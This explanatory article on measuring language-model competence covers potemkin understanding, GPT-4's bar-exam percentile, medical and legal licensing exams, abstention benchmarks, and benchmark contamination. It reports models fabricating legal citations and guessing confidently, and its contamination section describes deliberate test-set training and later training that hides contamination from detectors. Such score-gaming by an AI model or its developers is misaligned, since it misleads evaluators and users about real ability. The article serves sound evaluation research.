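For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. A classification question has two possible answers, so a guesser is right half the time. The researchers doubled the error rate for this task so that a guesser would score 1 and a perfect model 0. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models were wrong about 27% of the time. The other two rates are unadjusted proportions of wrong answers, since guessing is little help in generating or editing.

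(In the version that Mancoridis and colleagues published in the conference proceedings, the overall rate for classifying is 0.44. The seven models' rates printed above it average 0.55, so the lower figure looks like an error.)

The results differ a great deal by field. This table gives the average share of wrong answers across the seven models, with the doubling removed:

| Field | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
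|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

About four-fifths of the editing answers came from game theory, so the overall figure for editing says little about poems or biases.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that one correct definition is too little to serve as a keystone. A teacher might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before concluding that the student understands it. So they simulated larger keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and found only a modest improvement. But they set a demanding standard, counting a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. If its mistakes were independent, a model that is right 95% of the time would answer all ten correctly only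 about 60% of the time.

### Having the model mark its own work

A model that fails to use a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like the person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or it might have no consistent idea at all. To distinguish the two, the researchers asked nine models for examples and non-examples of each concept, then showed each model its own text in a separate conversation and asked whether it fitted the concept. With the doubling removed, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

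The second main procedure needs no human markers, so researchers can apply it to any subject:

1. Give the model a question from MMLU, the benchmark of examination-style questions.
2. If it answers correctly, have it write five new questions that test the same concept.
3. Have it answer each new question, and also write a version of the answer with a subtle error.
4. In a fresh conversation, ask the same model to mark each answer as correct or incorrect.
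5. Count a potemkin whenever the model rejects its original answer or accepts the sabotaged one.

In one published example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins and then wrote a new one, about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they would be third cousins, since they share great-great-grandparents, but then marked that answer wrong.

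The overall rate was 0.62, which means about 31% of the verdicts were wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkins. When the marker rejects an answer, either the answer or the marker is wrong, and they count both as misunderstanding. But the procedure misses the misunderstanding when the model approves its own wrong answer, so the true rate could be higher.

This reasoning holds only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. A model may also write an ambiguous question, fail to plant an error when asked to, or overlook a small error in an answer on a subject it knows well. A marker that approved everything would accept all the sabotaged answers and score 1, the same as a guesser. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.86 on this test, even though it had contradicted itself on less than 5% of its own examples in the earlier one. That gap is hard to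 explain if both tests measure understanding. The second test gives a lower bound on how often something goes wrong in writing, answering, sabotaging or marking, including errors that don't come from misunderstanding.

### Would people pass?

Mancoridis and colleagues describe a typical potemkin as a combination of answers that no human would give, but they didn't check this by giving people the same tasks. The psychologists in the study labelled posts and marked the models' answers. To support the claim that people would do better, the researchers rely on selected examples of mistakes that they think a person wouldn't make.

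A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes this its main complaint. It says that students memorise definitions all the time, and that some people can give examples of a concept they couldn't define. The post also suggests that the researchers doubled the error rates to make them look worse, so it halves every number. Halving is right for classifying, but the researchers had not doubled the rates for generating and editing, so these remain at 40%, twice what the post gives. Even with its figures too low, the post accepts that the results are some evidence that models generalise badly, and says that people would probably fail less often.

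Evidence from physics students supports the critic. Mazur (2007) writes in *Confessions of a converted lecturer* that after a couple of months of physics, all students can recite Newton's third law and most can use it in numerical problems, but many still believe that a heavy truck exerts a larger force on a light car than the car exerts on the truck. When Mazur gave a test of such questions at Harvard, one student asked whether to answer the way the course had taught or the way they actually thought about these things.

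Mazur then put two questions about electric circuits in the same examination. One was a simple question about what happens when a switch closes, and the other was a standard numerical problem on the same ideas, which most physicists would consider harder. Thirty-nine percent of the students did substantially worse on the simple question, and some got 10 points on the numerical problem and none on the simple one. These students had learned a procedure that worked on textbook problems.

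In interviews reported in *U-Shaped development of Newtonian concepts* (2010), students could explain Newton's third law clearly in the abstract, but in some situations they did not think to use it or could not see how it applied. The study calls this an application failure, and it closely resembles what Mancoridis and colleagues found in models.

So for people a definition is often not a keystone, and neither are many ordinary exam problems. The keystone argument still holds, since an examiner can add the question about the truck and the car, but the main experiment is undermined. If people can also define a concept correctly and then misapply it, a model that does so has not shown a non-human kind of misunderstanding. Definitions may work better as keystones for simple concepts. It is hard to imagine someone who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme but can't recognise one, and much easier to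 imagine someone who can define a Nash equilibrium but can't find one. The researchers are inconsistent about whether a definition is enough. In the conference version, their example of a person who has shown an understanding of haikus defines the form and gives a few examples, while in the other version the person only has to define it.

Another difficulty is that the formal argument assumes each person has one fixed interpretation. Wells and colleagues describe a rival theory, called knowledge in pieces, in which students have many small intuitions and the wording of a problem determines which ones they use. A student might then answer two questions differently even though a physicist would see them as the same. If people think this way, self-contradiction alone doesn't distinguish models from people either, although the amount might.

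### Understanding or execution?

Some of the failures look like trouble with carrying out a task. One game theory prompt asked for a game in which a player's equilibrium strategy was to choose the first action with a given probability. In a mixed equilibrium, players choose at random in such proportions that nobody gains by changing. For Player 1 to choose the first action 30% of the time, Player 2's two actions must pay equally well against that mixture:

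0.3a + 0.7c = 0.3b + 0.7d

Here a and c are Player 2's payoffs from one action, and b and d are the payoffs from the other. The numbers a = 9, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 6 work, because both sides come to 4.8. A person could know what a mixed equilibrium is and still get this wrong without pen and paper. The models were wrong 71% of the time when constructing games to order, but only 21% of the time when recognising the concepts in someone else's games. A lack of written reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, failed 63% of the construction tasks.

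The pattern is reversed for psychological biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of biases, but it was wrong about 31% of the time when classifying Reddit posts. A model that doesn't know what catastrophising is should struggle to write a convincing case of it, so the errors may instead reflect posts whose labels are debatable. The correct label was the one that at least two of three psychologists chose, and it is not obvious that a stranger's complaint about a secretive girlfriend shows naive cynicism. The samples are also small, with only 11 generated answers about biases from each model.

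The researchers' best-known example can also be read in two ways. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. Asked to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft", then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues see this as incoherence. But a person who writes a bad rhyme and notices it on rereading the line knows what a rhyme is. People usually reread a line before handing it in, while a model that answers at once has little opportunity to do so.

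The formal definition cannot separate these cases, because it requires the model to judge every text correctly. By that standard, a poet who once miscounts the syllables in a line has not understood haikus. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, call such accounts ability-based, because they define understanding by what a system can do. An account like this has to allow for some slips, or nobody would count as understanding anything. The distinction between these cases matters less to someone who just needs a working poem or a correct payoff table, because a model that can define these things but not produce them is a problem for that person either way.

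### Do models make human mistakes?

Researchers can also compare F_l and F_h more directly by checking whether models and students choose the same wrong answers. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) did this in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* with 3,202 multiple-choice questions that students had answered. When open models from the Llama and Qwen families chose a wrong option, it was the students' most common wrong option between 49% and 59% of the time. With three wrong options, chance would give 33%. When the researchers instead scored the text of each option separately, without showing the model the alternatives, the figure fell to between 39% and 44%.

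Whether 59% is high depends on how often mistaken students choose the most common wrong option. In an example the researchers invented to explain their method, 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the last, so only 46% of the mistaken students choose the most common one. By that standard, the models' errors could be about as typical as a student's.

Evidence is mixed on whether the questions that are hard for students are also hard for models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested 18 open models on reading, history and economics questions from American school tests and Cambridge English examinations. It compared the probability each model gave the right answer with the share of students who got it right. On the set with the best match, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56.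 On some history questions for fourth graders, some models were more confident on the questions that children found harder. But in college algebra, *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (Liu, Bhandari and Pardos, 2024) found that difficulty estimates based on GPT-3.5's answers correlated at over 0.8 with estimates based on students' answers.

None of this settles whether keystones work for models. A model could find different questions hard than people do, yet have only misunderstandings that some people share, which a keystone would catch. Multiple-choice tests are also poor at revealing strange mistakes, because the examiner has already written the wrong options, often with human errors in mind. A model that rejects haikus containing "frost" can't show that by choosing between A, B, C and D. The open-ended tasks that Mancoridis and colleagues used are better suited to finding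 such mistakes, but they need a human comparison group.

Developers have since replaced every model in that experiment with much stronger ones, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of either procedure on the models of late 2025 or 2026. The failure rates therefore describe an earlier generation, and o3-mini's low rate of self-contradiction suggests that at least part of the problem was already shrinking. More recent models still differ from people in some ways. *CogGym* (2026) compares people and models on published psychology experiments. In 15 of these experiments, new human participants matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62. These experiments measure how people typically respond, so a model could differ from people without misunderstanding anything.

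## What does a model's pass in a law or medical examination show?

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, a claim that newspapers and law professors repeated. GPT-4 almost certainly passed, but whether it beat 90% of candidates depends on which candidates it is compared with. Neither result shows whether it could do a lawyer's work.

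### One score, four ranks

The Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers, has 400 points. Half come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two practical tasks, in which candidates write from supplied documents. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for writing. Most states that use the exam require 270 to pass.

To turn 298 into a rank, one needs to know how everyone else scored, and the examiners don't publish that. OpenAI gave sources for its other percentiles but not for this one. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a likely origin in a footnote to a draft paper by Katz and colleagues, who had run the simulated exam. The footnote mentions a percentile chart from a recent sitting. The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois, which published them for a similar exam until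 2019. Martínez then worked out where the same score would rank in four groups of people:

1. **February candidates.** On the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating it. The middle candidate there scored about 264 in a February sitting and about 282 in a July one.
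2. **July candidates.** On the latest Illinois chart for July, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.
3. **First-time candidates.** Nationally, about 23% of July candidates are also repeating the exam, and on the multiple-choice half they score 16 points lower than first-timers. No chart covers first-timers alone, so Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve. He put its centre at 287.6, twice their average on the multiple-choice half, and inferred its width from the pass mark and pass rate in New York. On this curve, GPT-4 is at about the 62nd percentile.
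4. **Candidates who passed.** Martínez removed everyone on the curve who scored below 270. GPT-4 then falls to about the 48th percentile according to the paper's abstract, or the 45th according to its results.

The last step is easy to check. If 298 is at the 62nd percentile of a bell curve centred on 287.6, the standard deviation must be about 34 points, and about 30% of first-timers fall below 270. Out of every 100 first-timers, 70 therefore pass, and 32 of those score lower than GPT-4:

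(62 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 32 / 70 ≈ 46%

So the 45th percentile looks like the right figure. The ranks for each half of the exam vary even more:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

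GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Its rank falls because each step removes more of the weak candidates. The fall is largest for writing because Martínez removed everyone with a writing score below 135, half the pass mark, and GPT-4's 140 is just above that. But people pass on their total score, so some who scored below 135 in writing also became lawyers. GPT-4's writing rank among lawyers is therefore probably a little higher than the 15th percentile.

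OpenAI's phrase "test takers" fits the first row as well as the second, but few readers would have guessed that the comparison was mostly with people who had failed before. The bottom row is the most relevant for comparing GPT-4 with practising lawyers. Even that comparison needs some caution, because a candidate gains little from scoring far above the pass mark and may have stopped studying once a pass looked safe.

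### Did GPT-4 really score 298?

Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice half and got 75.6% of questions right, against 75.7% originally. Changing the prompt affected the score more. GPT-4 got 70.9% when the prompt just asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included sample questions with explained answers. Among July candidates, those scores are at the 70th and 95th percentiles.

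The writing score is harder to confirm. Official graders train for the job, follow a detailed guide for each essay and practise on 30 shared essays to keep their marks consistent. Katz and colleagues graded GPT-4's essays themselves. Some were lawyers, but they reported no training in bar grading and no use of an official guide. They compared the essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, but nobody outside the Maryland board knows what marks those answers received. The initial grading was not blind, though the team later gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded the team's.

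Some indirect evidence also suggests that the writing score was generous. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored only at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. This was no improvement on GPT-3.5, although GPT-4 had supposedly gained 80 percentile points over GPT-3.5 on the bar exam.

Katz and colleagues had answered much of this in their original paper. They granted that essay marking always varies somewhat, but argued that an error large enough to change their conclusion was unlikely, given the Maryland answers and the use of several reviewers. Their conclusion that GPT-4 passed seems right. The writing score would have to be more than 28 points too high for GPT-4 to have failed, and Martínez accepts that only wildly inaccurate marking could produce such an error. The percentile ranks are much more sensitive to marking errors.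 If the writing score were nine points too high, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 48th percentile of July candidates to the 31st.

### Examinations since GPT-4

There is now little dispute about how well models do on multiple-choice questions. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) tested four models from the summer of 2025 on the Japanese medical licensing examinations of 2019 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.2% of the 793 questions correctly, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok 4 95.6%. All four would have passed both examinations.

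The Japanese health ministry released the 2025 questions and answers in April 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None did significantly worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2019 one, so they had probably not just memorised the questions. The models also scored between 87% and 93% on questions that fewer than 70% of medical students had answered correctly. Their mistakes included confusing left and right on X-rays and CT scans, and choosing the wrong first step in complicated cases.

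In early 2026, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues ran a mock Thai bar examination with three essay questions on commercial law (*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, 2026). Forty-two people preparing for the bar wrote their answers by hand, and the researchers copied the answers of eight models into the same kind of booklet. The examiners had written the questions themselves, so no model could have seen them. The examiners did not know that any of the answers came from models.

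The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30, and the people averaged 12.0. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got 20, one point less than the best person. The researchers' table shows that three of the eight models reached the usual pass mark of 15, including GPT-5.4 Pro with 16. The researchers write that only two did, compared with 15 of the 42 people.

The first question, the hardest for the models, required distinguishing the rules for how partners run a business among themselves from the rules for what they owe outsiders. Gemini got 9 out of 10, but three models got 0 or 1. Those three may well have been able to state both sets of rules, since the legal code is public, and still failed to identify which set decided the case.

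Because there were only three questions, the totals also depend heavily on who marked them. Each examiner marked one question for everybody, then all three marked a small sample of answers. Some answers to the second question reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. The official marking rules do not cover this situation. A disagreement that large on one answer would be enough to turn GPT-5.4 Pro's pass into a fail.

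### What multiple choice leaves out

In a multiple-choice question, the examiner has already identified the issue, selected the relevant facts and listed the right answer among wrong ones, so the candidate only has to recognise it. Recognition can be much easier than recall, which is one reason some researchers replace the right option with "none of the other answers". In an essay, the candidate has to find the issue, choose the rule and explain how it applies.

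An examination for the Polish body that settles disputes over public contracts has a multiple-choice part and a written part, in which candidates write a judgment in an invented case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three models on it, with software that looked up laws and past rulings for them. On the multiple-choice part, GPT-4.1 got 74% and Bielik, a small Polish model, got 70%. Claude 4 Sonnet answered only 30 of the 50 questions before time ran out, and got 20 right. The written part had a pass mark of 50 out of 100, and the official examiners gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 30 and Bielik 8.

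All three judgments got zero for their use of legal provisions. They cited articles that were irrelevant or did not exist, and GPT-4.1's judgment partly addressed a problem that the case did not contain. The examiners said that the judgments looked professional at first glance. This appearance apparently swayed GPT-4o, which graded the same three judgments using the official criteria and a correct legal analysis. It gave them between 85 and 90 points, including 28 out of 30 for legal provisions. Automatic essay scores therefore deserve some suspicion, at least when the grader is a model of that generation.

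*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026) compares several models with two physicians on an examination in prenatal diagnosis. The models matched or beat both physicians on factual recall, but on questions about individual patients, even the best model was up to 25 percentage points behind the more senior physician. However, one physician is a weak basis for a human standard, and the models in the Japanese study got at least 94% of the clinical questions right.

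Low essay marks do not by themselves show that a model is worse than a person, since in Thailand the essays were about as hard for the human candidates as for the models. But a model's good multiple-choice score is a poor predictor of its essay score, and essays are closer to lawyers' daily work.

### Guessing

Multiple choice also hides what a candidate does when it does not know the answer. Suppose two candidates each know the answers to 80 out of 100 questions with four options. One leaves the other 20 blank and gets 80 points. The other guesses, is right about five times, and gets about 85. If the exam deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guesser would get only about 70. The multiple-choice half of the bar exam counts only correct answers, so it rewards guessing.

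This does little harm when the candidates are people. A newly qualified doctor who guessed on a few questions can still tell a patient "I need to look that up", and everyone understands that the examination was a special situation. Examiners cannot assume that a model understands this too, or that it shares the human misunderstandings on which the keystone argument depends. The Japanese examination has a partial safeguard: about ten of its questions include "taboo" options, and anyone who chooses more than three of these fails, whatever their total.

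Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions, in law, health and other fields, that takes off a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer. Its results in autumn 2026 show how much the marking matters. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68%, but had a net score of only 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. The rest of this table follows from the published figures:

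| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 58.5% | about 4.5% | about 37% | 54 |

Marked like the bar exam, Claude wins by almost ten points. With a penalty for wrong answers, it loses by eight.

Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the benchmark, also calculates what it calls a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not fully correct, including those where the model declined to answer. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures in the table imply a rate of roughly 69%. Not all of these wrong answers are guesses, since a model may also have learned something false, but the differences are too large to ignore. Claude Fable 5.1 had by far the highest rate of the three and also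 got the most questions right. Knowing many answers is evidently a separate ability from declining to answer when unsure, and most licensing examinations measure only the first.

Some newer tests of legal work add the missing penalty for fabrication. Harvey LAB-AA, which the same firm runs, gives AI agents 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. A document that contains a serious fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement, and a client would probably judge it the same way.

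### Do good scores lead to good advice?

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

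The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine being the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly gave each person access to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or put them in a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

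| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Roughly 47% | No significant difference from people with a model |

(The study gives the controls' advantage in the first column as an odds ratio of 1.76. If a third of the people with a model named a relevant condition, that works out at about 47%.)

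People with a model were worse at naming a condition than people without one, even though the models could do it almost perfectly on their own. Across all the groups, 43% chose the right course of action, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

Much of the information was lost in two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% when they were given the whole scenario. Many people then left the right suggestion out of their final answer. On average, the models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. People listed 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they did hardly better than someone picking from the model's suggestions at random. Shorter lists may explain part of the drop between the models' suggestions and people's final answers, since naming one relevant condition was enough to count as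 correct.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of those users supplied more later. But the users were not always at fault. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, yet one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

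When a user's message is incomplete, the model may also be at fault for not asking for more. Patients don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors learn to ask. A licensing examination can't show whether a model asks about missing symptoms, because each question already includes the important ones.

To check whether examination questions would have predicted these results, the researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing examinations. They compared each model's score on the questions with its users' results in the matching scenario and found the two largely uncorrelated. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20%. When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real people did, and its results did not predict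 which scenarios real people would find hard.

These results reflect two problems. The models could identify the conditions, but their interaction with users failed. They also chose the right course of action only 56% of the time when given the full scenario, so better conversation alone could not have fixed the advice. Llama 3 by itself was right 49% of the time, and its users did not do significantly worse.

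### Cases that unfold in stages

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in the models themselves, with no patients involved. They tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases, presenting each case one step at a time, as a doctor might meet it. The models had to list the conditions that could explain the symptoms (a differential diagnosis), then choose tests, make a final diagnosis and plan the treatment.

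The models' overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, but they often failed more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnosis. Both figures are possible because the questions ask the candidate to select every option that applies, and the failure rate counts any answer that is not completely correct. For example, suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. It gets all ten right with probability 0.85^10, or about 20%, so it fails about 80% of such questions.

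The weakness is real but smaller than the failure rate suggests. In the statistical analysis, accuracy on differential diagnosis was about 8 percentage points lower than on choosing tests, while accuracy on the final diagnosis was about 13 points higher than on choosing tests. That order makes sense because the test results are available by the final diagnosis, which is also the stage that a typical examination question most resembles.

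Rao and colleagues attribute the pattern to models settling on a single answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. This may be true, but the failure rates can't establish it, because a model failed whether it included one condition too many or stopped at the first. The study also has no human comparison, so it is unclear how many doctors would have selected exactly the right set of options.

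The two medical studies are out of date to different degrees. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using models that are now more than two years old and did not write out long reasoning before answering. Rao and colleagues included much newer models, such as GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, but left the optional reasoning settings off. Current models would very likely do better on the staged cases. Their performance with the public is harder to predict. A better model may ask more of the right questions, but the patient still has to answer them and decide whether to take the advice.

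## Is the model solving the question or remembering it?

The models in the Japanese medical study did as well on an examination published after their training cutoffs as on an older one, so they probably did not get their scores from memory. Most benchmarks don't allow this check because their questions have been on the web for years. Researchers can instead look for signs that a model has seen a question, or alter the question so that remembering it no longer helps. Changes in how developers train models have made these signs less reliable. Altered questions give better evidence, but a lower score on them can have several causes.

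### From copied questions to practice

The simplest kind of contamination is a copy of the benchmark and its answers in the training text. Copies often get there by accident because developers collect text from the web. A developer can also add them on purpose to raise a model's leaderboard ranking. Many developers search for copies and delete them, but paraphrases, translations and blog posts that explain the solution are much harder to find.

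A question can also be online without its answer. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, searched the web for questions from the final examination for Polish medical graduates. Of the 194 pages they found, 169 contained the question, but only 36 also gave the correct answer. Many of the others belonged to paid learning sites that hide the answer. A model trained on such a page may have memorized the question's wording, but it still has to work out the answer.

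A model's benchmark score can rise even if its training data contains none of the test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that developers may collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or save several versions of a model and release the one that scores best on it.

Heavy practice on one type of question is the hardest case to judge. GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, has 1,319 problems for testing and 7,473 for training. One problem asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to each of 2 friends twice a week (the answer is 624). A developer who trains a model on the 7,473 problems is using them as intended. It is hard to say why training it on a million more generated problems of the same type would be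 cheating, when teachers encourage students to work through past papers.

A model that has practised one type of problem can solve new problems of that type, whereas a memorised answer helps only with the question it came from. Even so, the score can mislead as a measure of general mathematical ability, because a heavily drilled model can outscore one that is better at mathematics but has seen few problems in that format.

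### Looking for traces

The main detection methods need different kinds of access:

| Method | Sign of contamination | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The question shares long runs of words with the training text | The training data, or a web search as a stand-in | Misses paraphrases |
| Masked option | The model can restore a hidden wrong option | The model's answers | Some options are easy to guess |
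| Preference for the original wording | The model picks out the original from several rewordings | The model's answers | The original may stand out for other reasons |
| Unusual confidence | The model gives the text a very high probability | The probability of each token, which commercial developers often withhold | Ordinary, predictable text also gets a high probability |

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* checked 513 MMLU questions for text overlap with web pages. It counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the correct answer, and 13.8% met both conditions. The search covered only part of the web, so the true share could be higher, but a question's presence online doesn't prove a particular model was trained on it.

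The same study hid wrong options from six models. Five restored the exact wording for 13% to 21% of the questions. The sixth, DeepSeek-R1, never did, but it also got only 29% of a sample of unaltered MMLU questions right, which suggests a fault in the scoring. The study's headline figure is much higher, with 72.5% of questions showing signs of memorization, but it includes partial matches and every case in which a model filled in a word missing from the question itself. Language models learn by predicting words from their context, so filling in a missing word is weak evidence that a model has seen the question.

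Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, tested for preference with SARA, a benchmark of tax cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reworded each case several times, and the models had to pick out the original. Because models favour some positions in a list, the researchers first ran the quiz with only rewordings. They then put the original in positions that the model rarely chose, and corrected the result for chance:

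κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the model picks the original, and p_e is how often it picks that position when the original is absent. If a model picks the original 70% of the time, and picks the same position 10% of the time when the original is absent, κ is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 67%. The models' maximum scores ranged from 29% for GPT-4o to 92% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Kordjamshidi and colleagues treat these scores as levels of contamination, which seems too strong, because a better model may be better at spotting the one version that another model didn't write. Lasik and colleagues ran a similar quiz on Polish medical examinations from different years. For Llama 3.3 70B, it indicated contamination of about 18% for the 2015 questions and between 13.5% and 18% for the 2026 questions. The model could not have seen the 2026 questions, so at least some of what the quiz detects is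 not memory.

To measure confidence, Zhang and colleagues took the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token of a GSM8K test problem, added these up, and divided the total by the problem's length:

(1/c) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Dividing by the number of characters, c, makes it possible to compare models that use different tokens. Models that gave the test problems higher probabilities tended to lose more accuracy on newly written ones, but there were many exceptions.

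### How later training hides contamination

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models to test whether the contamination could be detected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. It then scored 47.2% on average, compared with 38.4% for a copy given the same kind of training without the benchmark questions.

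The researchers then tried ten detection methods. They measured how often each method scored a question the model had seen higher than one it hadn't, so guessing would give 50%. Half the methods did little better than that. Three that rely on token probabilities averaged 73%, and one that also uses a comparison model reached 89%.

After a short round of reinforcement learning on other problems, the average score of the three probability methods fell to 58%, and with more training it fell to about 50%. The model had become more confident about all its answers, so the questions it had seen no longer stood out. One cause was clipping, a common rule that limits how much the model can change in one step. One of the detectors lost 14 points with clipping and only 2 without it.

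Most of the extra marks were still there. Wang and colleagues put the remaining advantage at 7.1 points, but they compared against a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. The advantage over a clean model that had reinforcement learning was 5 points.

Contamination was even harder to detect when it happened in the final step of training. The researchers ended a small reasoning model's training with benchmark questions and worked answers, and its average score rose from 48% to 60%. Nearly all the detectors performed close to chance, partly because the model also became more confident on similar questions it hadn't been trained on. These experiments show that a developer could hide contamination, even by accident, since most reasoning models go through reinforcement learning anyway. A clean result from a detector is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model wasn't trained on the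 test.

### New problems of the same kind

If nobody can tell whether a model has seen GSM8K, researchers can test the model on new problems of the same kind. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues created GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems written by people without help from language models. They kept the problems private and matched them to GSM8K's in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

Tests on people also showed that the new problems weren't harder than the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 new ones in the same time.

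Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost almost none. Even the models with large drops could solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points but still got more than half of the new problems right.

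The leading models probably held up because their developers removed the test problems from the training data more carefully, or because the models learned to solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues think the second reason is more likely, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be strange for a company to clean the data for just one of its models. A little contamination also doesn't always raise the score. They note that the makers of Llemma, an open mathematics model, found a few GSM8K problems in its training data, yet it showed almost no drop.

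### Changed numbers and useless facts

GSM1k shows how well a model solves new problems, but not whether it can still solve a problem when the numbers change. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Some versions had extra conditions, such as a discount on a phone bill over $10, and others had an added fact that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

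| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

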